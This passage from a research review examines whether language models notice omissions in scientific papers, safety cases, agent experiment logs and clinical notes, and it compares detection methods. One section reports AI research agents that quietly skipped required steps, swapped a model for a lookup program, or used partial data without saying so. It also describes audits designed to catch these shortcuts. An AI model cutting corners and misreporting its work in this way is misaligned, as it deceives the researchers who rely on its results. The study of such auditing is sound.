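Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, built a test called LimitGen from 500 papers on language processing. They used GPT-4o to edit 1,000 weaknesses of 11 kinds into the papers, and human experts checked the results. Many edits removed something, such as a baseline (an existing method to compare the new one with) or an ablation study (an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much it contributes). Others introduced a flaw, such as an unsuitable method.

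One edit removed all comparisons with older methods from a paper about recognising emotions but left in the claim that the new system improved a score by 1.99%. That claim should make a reader ask what the system was compared with.

Each model received only the edited paper and a prompt to give the main limitations of one specified aspect of the research, such as the experimental design. A model passed if one of its first three comments described the right kind of weakness. GPT-4o passed 52.0% of the time, while human experts passed 86.0% of the time on a sample of 50. MARG, a system in which several copies of the smaller GPT-4o mini work together, passed 68.1% of the time.

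These pass rates are hard to interpret because each aspect had only two to four kinds of weakness and the models had three tries. Someone could in principle pass about 94% of the time by writing three stock complaints for each aspect without reading the papers.

Xu and colleagues also scored how closely the best comment matched the planted weakness, from 1 to 5, with 0 for a failure. A 3 meant the comment was related to the weakness but not identical, and a 4 meant it described the same weakness in less detail. The averages imply that GPT-4o's comments that passed scored about 2.6 and the experts' about 4.1, so the experts usually named the actual gap, while GPT-4o often named something close to it.

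The table divides the 11 kinds of weakness into omissions and commissions and gives the pass rates for two models.

| Weakness | Type | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review too narrow | Omission | 100% | 100% |
| Too few datasets | Omission | 64.5% | 58.3% |
| No account of how the data were cleaned | Omission | 61.6% | 44.0% |
| Too few measures of performance | Omission | 50.4% | 52.0% |
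| Too little analysis of the results | Omission | 46.4% | 72.0% |
| Missing baseline | Omission | 27.0% | 41.7% |
| Missing ablation study | Omission | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| Unsuitable dataset | Commission | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Unsuitable method | Commission | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Inaccurate description of earlier work | Commission | 41.0% | 56.2% |
| Irrelevant citations | Commission | 0% | 0% |

Overall, GPT-4o mini pointed out about 53% of the omissions and 42% of the commissions, so these results don't suggest that omissions are harder to notice. But the two kinds of weakness also differ in many other ways, and the models never reviewed the unedited papers. The perfect scores for narrow literature reviews may only mean that both models make this complaint about nearly every paper.

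Missing ablation studies were among the hardest weaknesses for both models to identify, perhaps because the models used their three comments on other problems with the experiments. GPT-4o's percentages are imprecise, since they are all consistent with samples of only 12 to 25 papers.

AI reviewers seem to overlook missing baselines partly because they lack background knowledge. When GPT-4o also received extracts from five related papers, its pass rate for missing baselines rose from 41.7% to 66.7%. The extracts presumably showed which methods researchers in the field normally compare.

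Xu and colleagues also compared the models' comments with human reviews of 1,000 real conference submissions. About 34% of GPT-4o's comments on experimental design matched something a human reviewer had written, but only 7% of its comments on literature reviews did. The unmatched comments may still be correct, because human reviewers overlook things too.

All of these models date from 2024. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested newer models on ten psychology papers with ten planted errors each. The models found the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting text such as the explanation of how a study had calculated its main measure.

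The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the research plan in advance) and its assurance that it reported every measure and exclusion. None of the systems asked about the missing information, without which readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

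All seven missed errors were omissions, which suggests that omissions are harder to find, but Litvak doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were omissions. If half of them were, and both kinds were equally hard to find, the chance that all seven missed errors would be omissions would be less than 1%. If 80 of them were, the chance would be about 20%. Litvak also used deletions to make the test harder, so these deletions may be harder to find than typical omissions.

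Litvak didn't measure false alarms either. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, so an author would have to read about 51 per paper. Some of the comments that matched no planted error may have described real flaws in the original papers.

Two other studies provide better evidence about false alarms but less about omissions. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 comments by human and AI reviewers on 82 papers from Nature journals. The AI reviewers raised valid criticisms that the human reviewers had missed, but they also made more factually incorrect comments. These findings cover all kinds of criticism, not just omissions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures false alarms on clean papers, but the benchmark excludes missing controls and inadequate experiments because they generally have no clear right answer.

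### Gaps in safety arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers write them for products such as aircraft, cars and medical devices, and the longest run to hundreds of pages. They put the main claim at the top and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test result. For a pump that gives patients painkillers, one smaller claim might be that the design prevents overdoses.

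A defeater is a reason a safety argument may fail. If the argument claims that a drone has enough battery charge to finish its mission, one defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate. The argument has a gap if it doesn't address that possibility.

Some gaps are easy to see in a diagram of the argument because a claim has nothing underneath it. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review three safety cases and a similar argument about the security of a messaging system. All four noticed some unsupported claims, but none did so consistently, and they sometimes missed every one.

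DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the safety case for a painkiller pump gave no evidence for its claim about preventing overdoses. Gemini 2.0 Flash noticed this too, but also wrongly reported that the claim about underdoses had no evidence. The safety case used the label "G3" for both claims, which apparently caused the error.

The models also raised false alarms about supporting documents that the researchers hadn't given them, just as a code reviewer can when a permission check is in another file.

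Yu and colleagues had no answer key, so they couldn't calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Instead, one of the researchers rated 960 model-written reviews for qualities such as usefulness. Finding unsupported claims also doesn't need a language model, because a simple program could list every claim in the diagram that has nothing beneath it. A model would be more useful for finding problems that the diagram doesn't show.

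In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, now a very old model, could find gaps in safety arguments. They gave it one claim at a time from two safety cases and asked for every reason the claim might fail. One case covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and the other a drone's battery. Human analysts had identified 123 such reasons, called defeaters, in total.

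In both cases, GPT-3.5 fully identified more than half of the analysts' defeaters and partly identified more than a third. It missed only 17 altogether. Those it missed tended to question an assumption behind the claim. For example, one claim about the collider relied on the system detecting the loss of a particular radio-frequency signal. The analysts asked whether another signal of a similar frequency could prevent the system from detecting that loss. GPT-3.5 never questioned whether the system was monitoring the right signal.

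The model also thought of defeaters that the analysts hadn't. When asked for more defeaters for the drone battery, it produced five new ones that the researchers considered realistic. One was that the drone might use extra power to dodge attacking birds, which sometimes attack drones. But it also repeated itself and suggested far-fetched problems, such as budget constraints. Gohar and colleagues don't report how many of its suggestions were useless, so it's unclear how long an analyst would spend sorting through them.

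The task was easier than a full review because the researchers chose each claim and told the model to look for ways it could fail. Someone reviewing a 500-page safety case has to decide which claims to question. The test also couldn't show whether GPT-3.5 would notice a hazard the safety case never mentioned, because every prompt started from an existing claim. Gaps of that kind misled people in the fault-tree experiments, who gave too little weight to causes missing from the diagram.

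Neither study planted both omissions and comparable errors in the same safety case, and no published study seems to have done so. It is therefore unknown whether models miss omitted hazards more often than false claims about safety.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The score reflects overall judgement, so it doesn't show whether models notice gaps either. A model that chose the wrong proposal would get the same score whether it overlooked a missing experiment or overestimated a bad idea.

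### Why a finished paper can hide skipped steps

AI agents can now run experiments and write papers about them. If an agent skips a step and doesn't mention it, a reviewer who sees only the paper may have no way to find out. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warns that such a reviewer couldn't tell even if an agent had invented all of its ablation studies.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found that two AI research systems sometimes used only part of the data they were given, or created their own data, without saying so in their papers. Readers would assume the results came from the full dataset.

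The researchers then had a language model check for four kinds of poor research practice, such as choosing which experiments to report by looking at their test results. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites later figures of 53.7% and 81.5% from the same research group. The later test had equal numbers of sound and flawed cases, so 53.7% is little better than guessing.

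These results show why a reviewer needs the logs, but they don't measure how well a model notices skipped steps, because most of the failures were bad choices by the agent rather than omissions.

### How an auditor finds a step that an agent never took

In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked specifically for shortcuts in 30 runs where AI agents tried to reproduce published machine-learning experiments. This is a different team from the one that studied safety cases. They found problems in 17 runs, often several at once. In 16 runs, the agent stopped before doing everything required. In six, it changed the experiment without reporting the change, for example by training for less time, and in five it left out or replaced a central part of the method.

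The table gives three examples, along with evidence that an auditor could look for.

| What the experiment required | What the agent did | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A model that writes answers using retrieved text | Replaced the model with a program that looked up exact matches | Code that runs the model, and its output |
| A summarising model that had already been trained | Started with an untrained model after a download failed | A log entry showing that the trained model loaded |
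| Tests of three configurations and a comparison with other methods | Tested one configuration and skipped the comparison | Results for every configuration and method |

In the first example, the lookup program matched the expected scores, so a reviewer would have seen no error message or bad result. The reviewer could find the fault only by checking whether the required model ever ran.

To make such checks possible, Yu and colleagues write a "contract" before the agent starts. This is a structured file that lists what the original paper requires, including the parts of the method, the amount of data, the comparisons and the measures of success. An audit then has three steps:

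1. Take one requirement from the contract.
2. Look in the code, logs and results for evidence that the agent met it.
3. If there is no such evidence, report the requirement as unmet, even if the program ran without errors.

If a contract requires 50,000 training images and the log shows that the program loaded 5,000, an auditor who reads only the log might see nothing unusual, since 5,000 images is enough for some experiments. An auditor who also has the contract only has to compare the two numbers to find the shortfall.

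The contract also helps separate harmless changes from shortcuts. If the computer runs out of memory, the agent can process fewer images at a time, as long as it compensates in the training procedure, but it is not allowed to shrink the images from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64, because that would change the experiment.

The system that Yu and colleagues built makes three kinds of checks. The first compares the results with those in the original paper. The new method must do better or worse than the baseline in the same direction as before, and its score must be close enough to the published one:

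|new score − published score| / |published score| ≤ tolerance

If the published score was 80 and the tolerance is 5%, a run that scores 78 passes this part of the check, because the difference is 2.5%. But it would also pass if the agent had reached 78 with a lookup program.

The second check therefore compares the meaning of the code and logs with the contract, to catch changes to the data or procedure. The third searches the code's structure for required components, such as a particular neural network layer. A run passes only if it passes all three checks.

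Turning off the second check lowered the reproductions' average quality score by 5.5 points, from 44.2 to 38.7. Turning off the code check lowered it by 1.6 points, and the results check by 0.7. This suggests that matching results are weak evidence that an agent followed the procedure. But the score measures the quality of the finished work, not how many skipped steps each check caught.

Yu and colleagues report no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the auditor. They counted a run as clean if it passed all three checks, so the 13 clean runs could include shortcuts the checks missed. They also didn't plant skipped steps and comparable errors in otherwise sound runs, and no other study seems to have done this with work logs. Many of the shortcuts would be hard to classify as omissions or errors, since an agent that replaces a model with a lookup program has both left something out and added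 something wrong.

An auditor can also misinterpret the evidence. A required component may appear in the code even though the program never uses it, as with the ownership check in the memo application. An agent might write in its log that it completed a step when it didn't, or complete a step without recording it. The step's output, such as a file of results for each configuration, is stronger evidence than the agent's description.

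The method works best for reproductions, because the original paper supplies most of the requirements. For new research, someone has to write the contract from a plan and general knowledge of what such an experiment needs. If that person forgets to require a control group, the agent can leave it out and still pass the audit.

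## Why are omissions harder for language models to find?

Nobody has established why language models often miss omissions. One explanation is that a model's attention mechanism can only operate on text that is present. Another is that a reviewer has to think of a missing item before checking for it. A third is that an absence means little unless the record is complete, and models are bad at judging whether it is. The second explanation has the best support, but it applies to people too. Any explanation also has to account for exceptions, such as the AI code reviewers that did no worse on missing security checks than on flawed ones.

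### How attention works

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that use a mechanism called attention to pass information between words. Take a passage of four lines:

1. The baker lit the oven.
2. The dough had risen overnight.
3. It felt soft and warm.
4. The first customers knocked.

To interpret "it" in line 3, the model has to connect the word with "dough" in line 2. For this it computes three lists of numbers for every word. The query encodes what information would help to interpret the word, the key encodes what the word can be matched on, and the value holds the information to pass along. The model compares the query for "it" with the keys of the words up to that point, which gives each of them a score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

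weight of a word = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all the words compared

If the only words were "baker", "oven" and "dough", with scores of 1, 1 and 3, "dough" would get about 79% of the weight and the other two about 11% each. The model mixes the values in those proportions, so "it" receives mostly information about the dough. Real models work with tokens instead of whole words and run many of these comparisons in parallel, in units called heads.

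Now suppose a model reads the four lines and then a copy without line 2. Fu and colleagues hypothesize that the model struggles to notice the omission because the copy has no keys for the missing line, so no query can find it there. An added line would have its own keys.

### Marking the gaps

To test this idea, Fu and colleagues put a marker in the copy wherever they had deleted a line. They tried two markers, the words "missing line" in angle brackets and a row of ten underscores. The table shows average F1 scores on AbsenceBench, multiplied by 100.

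| Model | No marker | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

With the worded marker, Claude's score rose by 25%, GPT-4.1-mini's by 47% and Llama's by 54%. The larger percentages partly reflect lower starting scores, since GPT-4.1-mini and Claude both gained about 16 points.

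The result fits the attention hypothesis, but it fits other explanations equally well, because a marker also shows where the gap is. With a marker, a model only has to find the preceding line in the original and copy the line after it. This would help a model that had lost its place in a long poem or would not otherwise have checked that spot, regardless of what its attention mechanism could do.

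The lack of a key doesn't seem to be the whole problem. Both markers gave the model something to attend to, but the worded one raised scores by 2 to 8 points more than the underscores did, so its meaning seems to have mattered. GPT-4.1-mini also scored only 50.4 on poems with every gap marked, so it still had serious trouble working out which lines were missing even when the text showed where they had been.

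The copy still has a line break at the gap, because every line in these documents ends with one, and a line break is a token with a key. In the bakery example, the break after line 1 is where line 2 used to be, but it looks like every other line break.

### Can attention register that nothing is there?

To find an added line, a model has to notice that the original contains no match for it. Models did this very well in tests on AbsenceBench material, though some of the added lines were conspicuous for other reasons. Attention must therefore be able to detect a failed search in at least some cases.

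Researchers have also studied theoretically how a transformer can represent a failed search. Attention weights have to add up to one, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that models direct the surplus to the first token, called an attention sink, whose value is close to zero and so adds almost nothing.

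*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require an attention sink. In the task it studies, a model must output an average of the earlier tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer model with standard attention that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its weight on the first token wherever there is no trigger. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also describes two examples in real models: an attention head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start of the text, and one in Llama 2 7B that is active on code but dormant on Wikipedia articles.

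The same trick can detect whether there is a match. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which a head compares a candidate with a fixed anchor, such as the first token. Suppose a true match scores 1, anything else scores at most 0.8, and the anchor always scores 0.9. If the candidate matches, it scores higher than the anchor, and the head outputs the candidate's value. Otherwise, the anchor scores higher, and the head outputs a default that means "not found".

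Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*. Their model reads a sequence with no repeated tokens and must give equal probability to every token that didn't appear. If the vocabulary is the numbers 1 to 9 and the input is 2, 5, 1, it should give 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 a probability of one sixth each. They prove that a single layer of attention can do this. Each token in the input lowers its own score, so the tokens that never appeared have the highest scores.

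The method gets less precise as the input grows, because attention averages over the whole input and each token contributes less. If the scores of absent and present tokens differ by more than a margin C for inputs of one and two tokens, and the model meets a further balance condition, the guaranteed margin for an input of s tokens is 2C/s, or a tenth of C at 20 tokens. AbsenceBench scores also fell on longer poems, but this is only suggestive evidence of the same effect. The model in the proof has a fixed vocabulary, so it doesn't have to infer what should be there.

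These results show what attention can do, but trained language models may not use it this way when they compare documents. No published study seems to have looked inside a model while it worked on AbsenceBench, although Fu and colleagues called for such research. Standard interpretability tools might miss the relevant parts of a model. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes neurons in image classifiers that respond to the absence of something because its presence suppresses them. A common way to interpret a neuron is to search for the image that activates it most, but for these neurons that image just leaves out the suppressing object.

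The order of the two texts may matter more than the missing key. AbsenceBench's standard prompt gives the original first, and these models let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When a model reads an added line in the copy, it can look back at the original and find no match. When it reads a deleted line in the original, it hasn't reached the copy yet, so it can detect the deletion only later, from another position. This is still a limit on attention, but reasoning could get around it, because a model that writes out its comparison can look back at both texts for each line in turn.

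Claude 4 Sonnet later scored 98.6 on the poems, which is also hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what transformers can do, unless a comparison program produced that score.

### A missing item has to come to mind

A missing entry isn't written down, so a reviewer has to think of it before checking for it. Chen and colleagues turn this into a formal argument about what a review can guarantee.

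Suppose a patient's record lists one allergy, to penicillin. A reviewer can ask an infallible expert whether the patient is allergic to any substance the reviewer names. If the penicillin entry is wrong, the reviewer can find out with one question. To look for omissions, the reviewer asks about latex, aspirin and peanuts, and the answer is no each time. The patient could still be allergic to wasp venom, and the reviewer wouldn't find out without asking about it.

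The argument makes three assumptions about the reviewer:

- It can ask only about items it can name.
- It can't ask about every possible item outside the list.
- It has no count of how many items there should be, and no other guarantee that the list covers everything.

Under these conditions, no reviewer can certify that nothing is missing, however well they judge individual items. Knowing how many items there should be would help only partly. A reviewer who knew the patient had two allergies would realise one was missing, but would still have to find out which.

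Repeated review can therefore leave omissions untouched. Suppose an answer key should have ten entries but has only seven of them, plus two wrong ones. Reviewers who only strike out errors will eventually remove the two wrong entries, but the key will still lack three answers. Reviewers who suggest additions can supply some of the missing answers, but they may also add new errors.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that a reviewer can't be certain that nothing is missing. Chen and colleagues are clear that a reviewer may still notice an omission. The argument applies equally to people, so it can't explain why a model would do worse than a person. It also has little bearing on cases where the reviewer has the complete original or a transcript, because the reviewer can then see every candidate. GPT-5.1 could see every candidate in Chen's word-list keys and still had trouble finding missing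 entries, so something besides a shortage of candidates must have caused the trouble. The cause may have been the lack of reasoning, since the model didn't go through the words one at a time.

A task with conversations gives better evidence that models overlook things they could recognise. The model has to pair each expression of emotion with its cause, such as an angry reply with the insult before it. *Generation or Judgement?* (2026) compared listing all the pairs with judging one proposed pair at a time. Across six test conditions, judging recovered between 25.8% and 74.9% of the correct pairs that the models had left off their lists. These figures may overstate what the models could recognise, because they count only correct pairs, and a model that accepted every proposal would score 100%.

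Results for clinical notes are consistent with this. Fox and colleagues predicted that rewording the question "is anything missing?" would mainly change how readily a judge flagged notes, because the question gives the judge nothing to check. Their results matched the prediction. Naming particular facts to look for, however, did improve detection.

### When an absence is evidence

A guest list without Anna's name shows that she wasn't invited only if the list is complete. If it is just the first page, nobody can tell from it whether she was invited. The names on the page may be identical in both cases, so the reader has to judge how much the list covers.

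Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether language models make this distinction. They wrote 2,500 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same question and the same facts, which never included the item asked about. In one case the evidence covered everything the question asked about, so the right answer was "no". In the other it didn't, so the right answer was "unknown". Half of the "unknown" cases used a partial source, and the other half used a source that was complete only for something narrower, such as an index of a conference's main-track papers when the question concerned all its papers.

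The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5 with seven kinds of prompt. With the simplest prompt, the models answered "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where they should have answered "unknown". They answered "unknown" in 1% to 22% of the cases where the evidence justified a "no". When the prompt stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models got both answers right in 68% to 80% of pairs, up from 23% to 48%.

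Wording greatly affected whether models recognized that a source might be incomplete. In one pair of cases, the question is whether a conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and the evidence lists three other titles. One version attributes them to the conference's "master index" and the other to its "highlights digest". Under the four main prompts, models answered 82% to 100% of the complete cases of this kind correctly, but only 0% to 28% of the partial ones. When the text stated explicitly whether the source was complete, the same models got both cases right in 95% to 100% of pairs, provided they had the rule and could reason. So they could apply the rule, but they didn't infer from "highlights digest" that papers might be missing.

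Some of these errors are debatable, because Min and colleagues set the correct answers by construction and report no results for people, who might also hesitate over what a "briefing summary" covers. But the problem also appeared with real documents. Claude Haiku 4.5, with the rule and reasoning, gave the right answer for every complete set of conference titles and for 98.1% of the sets that covered only one of two collections, but for only 27.8% of the partial lists.

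Telling the models to answer "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced one type of error with another. Compared with stating the rule alone, it cut Qwen's unjustified "no" answers from 27% to 13% but raised its unnecessary "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%.

This tendency probably makes reviewers report too many omissions, such as a "missing" permission check that is actually in shared code. It can also make them miss faults when the reference document is incomplete, because they may assume that nothing is wrong if the reference doesn't mention an issue.

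Shah, Kakade and Patel tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) using internet standards, which newer documents often replace. Each judge checked an answer that cited a replaced standard. The judge always saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents, and in some conditions it also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the links from that record, so for 24 faulty answers the line wrongly described the old standard as in force.

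| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The judges did worse when they had more information. Part of the drop may have occurred because they believed the false statement "In force". But detection also fell when the line stated, truthfully, that no replacement was recorded. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but also brought some false alarms. The warning helped Gemma much less.

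The faults in this experiment were wrong citations, which are errors of commission, and the omission was in the record. But the same thing could easily happen with missing content. A reviewer whose checklist has no entry for allergies might approve a note that doesn't mention them more readily than a reviewer with no checklist.

### Do people and models fail for the same reasons?

Fu and colleagues argue that models fail "for completely different reasons than humans do". Their main evidence is that the same models are excellent at finding a sentence planted in a long text but poor at finding one deleted from it. But people also show sharp contrasts between similar tasks, as in Treisman and Souther's searches for circles with and without a line, so we can't infer the cause of such a gap from its size.

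Both people and models must expect something before they can notice that it is absent. The mechanics in the fault-tree study underrated causes they knew well, much as a model can recognise a pair that it failed to list. Shah's judges also seem to have trusted the replacement record, as people may have trusted whoever drew the fault tree.

The clearest difference between people and models is in how they can check a text. Someone comparing two copies of a poem can keep a finger on each and move down line by line, while a model that has to answer immediately can't write down its place. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, its difficulty with listing words almost disappeared, which suggests that at least some failures come from skipping the step-by-step check.

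Fox and colleagues' comparison with the doctors in Biro's study can't settle the question, because the doctors and the AI judges had different tasks.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A better version of the placeholder experiment would put an identical marker between every two lines of the copy, whether or not anything was missing there. The model would have a token to attend to at every possible omission, but the markers wouldn't reveal which omissions were real. If scores still rose, the attention hypothesis would gain support. If the improvement vanished, the original markers had probably helped by showing where text was missing.

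Researchers could also show the model the shortened copy before the original. The model could then look back for a match as it reads each line of the original, so scores should rise if reading order is the problem. Fu and colleagues report no such test.

Researchers would need to change what particular attention heads do to test the attention hypothesis inside a model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that the words a model attends to most aren't always the ones that determine its answer, so attention weights alone are weak evidence. In a convincing experiment, researchers would find the heads that match lines between the two versions, switch them off, and check whether the model got worse at finding deletions while its other reading skills stayed intact.

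A follow-up question would show whether a model had failed to think of the missing item. After the model approves a note that doesn't mention allergies, a researcher could ask whether the note mentions them. If the model correctly answers no, it could read the note but hadn't checked for allergies. If it answers yes, it misread the note. To test whether it matters that a note is presented as complete, the researcher could change only the sentence that says whether it is the full record or an extract.

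None of these experiments would settle whether people fail for the same reasons as the models. Finding out would require testing people on AbsenceBench, both with unlimited time and under conditions that prevent line-by-line comparison. If people did worse on longer poems, as the models did, but only when they couldn't compare line by line, the difference between people and models would probably be in how they do the task.

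## What helps an AI reviewer find omissions?

The most effective method so far is to have a model list what the work should contain and then check for each item separately. In the most detailed study, one method of this kind found about a quarter of the clinical notes with an omission and another found just over a third, both with few false alarms. Rewording the question, voting and automated prompt search helped much less. Written checklists also help models review medical papers, but a model probably won't check for an item that isn't on the list.

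### Changing the question or the answer format

Fox and colleagues tested several simple remedies on their clinical notes. Telling the judge to look for missing information as well as false statements raised paired discrimination on omissions by an average of 0.05. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no added about the same, and combining eight answers added about 0.04. Even with all three changes, the judge reached only 0.63.

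On single notes, the main effect of these changes was fewer missed omissions but more false alarms. The same trade-off appeared on the MEDEC texts, which contain no omissions. Adding a completeness instruction raised the share of faulty texts the judge flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised the share of sound texts flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. The instruction made the judge more likely to flag any text, without making it better at distinguishing faulty texts from sound ones.

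One change in wording improved detection without raising the false-alarm rate. The instructions for Composo's production judge included a rule that omissions were not errors. When the researchers deleted that rule, the judge's detection rate fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. When they also told the judge to report clinically significant omissions, its detection rate rose to 25.6%, and it still flagged 12.1% of complete notes, the same share as before. It therefore seems worth telling a reviewer explicitly to look for omissions.

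### Automated prompt search

Fox and colleagues also used a program called GEPA to write the prompts. It runs a prompt on example notes, has a model read the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the rewrites that score better.

In the main search, GEPA chose between prompts using notes from 20 consultations, and the researchers then tested the winners on 47 others. On the first set, two of the winners beat the original prompt by 5.2 and 7.3 points of paired discrimination (a point is 0.01), so testing on that set alone would have suggested that they worked. On the second set, the first scored 2.3 points lower than the original and the other only 0.4 points higher. Both of these differences could easily be noise, since three runs of the original prompt on the same notes differed by up to 12 points.

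The judge had to answer without reasoning during the search, so the search couldn't fairly test prompts that asked for a long series of checks. One such prompt, from an earlier search, told the judge to list the important facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. Without reasoning, the judge using this prompt flagged 23.0% of the notes with omissions and 21.9% of the complete ones.

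### Giving the judge time to reason

When the researchers let the judge reason, the inventory prompt's paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.546 to 0.669. A plain prompt that asked about faithfulness and completeness improved about as much, from 0.570 to 0.670. But their best handwritten prompt hardly changed (0.635 to 0.649), so the benefit depends on the prompt.

Reasoning also made the judges better at spotting false statements, and the gap between omissions and commissions widened. That part of the test had only 20 commissions, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Reasoning didn't help with facts that the note still stated elsewhere. On those, the judges stayed close to chance with every prompt.

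### Listing the facts and checking each one

The larger improvement came from enumerate-then-check. Fox and colleagues built a system, which they call a pipeline, that works in five steps:

1. A model reads the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, with evidence for each. It never sees the note.
2. A second model removes facts that are unsupported, repeated or unnecessary in a note. It grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
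3. A third model reads the note and the list, and answers for each fact whether the note contains all of it, part of it or none of it. It doesn't see the grades, in case they influence how hard it looks.
4. If it marks a fact as absent, another model looks again. To overrule the verdict, this model must quote the words that state the fact, and a program confirms that the quotation is in the note.
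5. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The model does not see the note in the first step, because a model that has read it may list only what the note already mentions. The researchers' program checks the prompt for text from the notes and stops if it finds any.

Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, two weeks of breathlessness and a job as a gardener. The pipeline might produce this table:

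| Fact from the consultation | Grade | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Allergic to penicillin | Critical | No |
| Breathless for two weeks | Critical | Yes |
| Works as a gardener | Peripheral | No |

It would flag the note because of the allergy and ignore the missing job.

A simpler version without the grading averaged 0.786 on omissions in the 47 consultations kept aside for testing. The best ordinary judge scored between 0.531 and 0.649 on the same notes.

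This test may favour the pipeline, because the researchers built their answer key in much the same way and used the same model to list the facts. But a cruder system with different prompts and another model to list the facts scored 0.801 on the same notes, so the advantage doesn't seem to come only from matching the answer key.

A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the full pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which had given which verdict, the physician agreed with the pipeline every time. However, this physician had designed the system and co-written the paper.

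### What the list and the closed checks each contribute

Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list of facts but still asked it for a single score, to separate the effect of the list from that of the closed checks. Neither this judge nor the simpler pipeline used reasoning.

| Method | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| One score, no list | 0.570 |
| One score, with the list | 0.634 |
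| A separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 |

The list accounted for about 30% of the total gain (0.064 of 0.216), and the separate verdicts accounted for the rest. This split is approximate because the researchers ran the middle condition only once and the two lists weren't identical. The judge that gave one score reached only 0.699, even with both the list and reasoning.

A judge with a list can still read the list, form a general impression of the note and give it an 8. The judge in this experiment used only four different scores for 198 notes. A judge that has to answer "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?" can't substitute a general impression.

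### Why an average hides a missing fact

After a pipeline has judged whether a note contains each fact, it still has to decide whether to flag the note. If it flags notes that contain a low share of the facts, it could flag a sound note and miss one with a serious omission. The lists had about 38 facts, so a note that lacks only the penicillin allergy would contain 37 of 38, or 97.4%, while a sound note that leaves out three trivial details would contain 35 of 38, or 92.1%.

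In the experiment, complete notes scored an average of 95.3% and notes with an omission 92.9%. With the threshold set to flag 2.1% of complete notes, the pipeline caught only 7.6% of the notes with omissions. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same verdicts.

The rule depends heavily on the grades. If the pipeline also flagged notes that lacked a supporting fact, its detection rate on the full test set would rise to 59.0%, but it would flag 35.7% of the complete notes. The physician reviewed ten of the facts that had triggered flags and at first considered only one critical, then six after a second look with more context. The physician considered all ten clinically important, so a clinic could reasonably want to know about them.

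### Two methods that worked

The inventory prompt became a usable detector once the judge could reason. The judge then gave nearly all complete notes a perfect 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs. The table compares this method with the pipeline on the full test set.

| | Pipeline | Inventory prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
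| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the flag contains | The missing fact, its grade and a supporting quotation | A score below 10 |

If 180 of 1,000 notes had an omission, matching Taylor's figure of 18%, the pipeline would raise about 44 correct flags and 22 false ones, while the inventory prompt would raise about 66 correct flags and 51 false ones. A reader could check the pipeline's flags much faster, because each one specifies a fact to look for, but the pipeline would miss 136 of the 180 omissions, compared with 114 for the inventory prompt.

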